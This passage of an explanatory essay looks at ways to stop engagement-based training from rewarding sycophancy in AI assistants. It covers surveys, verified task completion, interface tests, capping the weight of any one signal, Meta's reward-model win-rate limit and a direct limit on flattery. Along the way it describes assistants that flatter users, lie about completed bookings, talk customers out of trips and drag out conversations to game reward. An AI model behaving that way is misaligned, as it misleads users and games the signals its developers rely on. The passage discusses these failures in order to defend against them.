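Surveys can also measure unwanted use. If people wanted five answers and read nine, they read four too many, so the formula gives *p*/(1 − *p*) = 4 and *p* is 80%. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regret, because someone who never visits has nothing to regret. They suggest using the few survey responses to find where engagement and satisfaction rise together, then relying on the much larger behaviour logs only there. Even a late survey can miss flattery if the user still believes it.

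Completed tasks are better evidence when a company can check the result. In Williams and colleagues' booking test, rewarding the model for real tickets would have given it nothing for lying. Customers whom the model talked out of the trip would also have to count as failures, or it could still gain by dissuading them. Completion alone doesn't penalise a model for spreading its help over more messages than necessary, because a user who wants a passport gets it either way. Penalising every extra message would, but it would also discourage useful questions. When someone wants company or comfort, there is often no task to complete.

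Interface tests can show which messages people don't need. A company could remove the questions an assistant asks at the end of its replies for a random half of its users. If those users complete as many tasks as the other half and are just as satisfied a week later, but send fewer messages, the questions were mostly prolonging conversations. Kleinberg and colleagues propose using suggested breaks on media platforms in a similar way. If many people leave when a break interrupts them, they were probably staying on impulse.

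Limiting the weight of any one signal is easier, since it requires no new data. In the invented GPT-4o example, the flattering answer would not have won if ratings had made up less than 40% of the reward. A real company wouldn't know that threshold in advance. The limit also fails if several signals share a bias. For example, if replies, session length and return visits each make up 20% of the reward, engagement still accounts for 60% of it.

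Nie and colleagues describe a limit used at Meta. In the twelfth version of their character model, the win rate according to the reward model jumped to 70.7%, but real engagement fell, so they decided to keep later versions below 65%. This guards against a model that does better with the reward model than with people, but it doesn't remove engagement bias, because engagement was still the goal.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes limiting flattery directly. The resulting model would be as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce, but would flatter no more than the model did before that training. This could preserve most of what the company learned from its users' reactions. But the company would have to measure flattery reliably, including the kind that appears only with a few vulnerable users, and the original model may already flatter too much.
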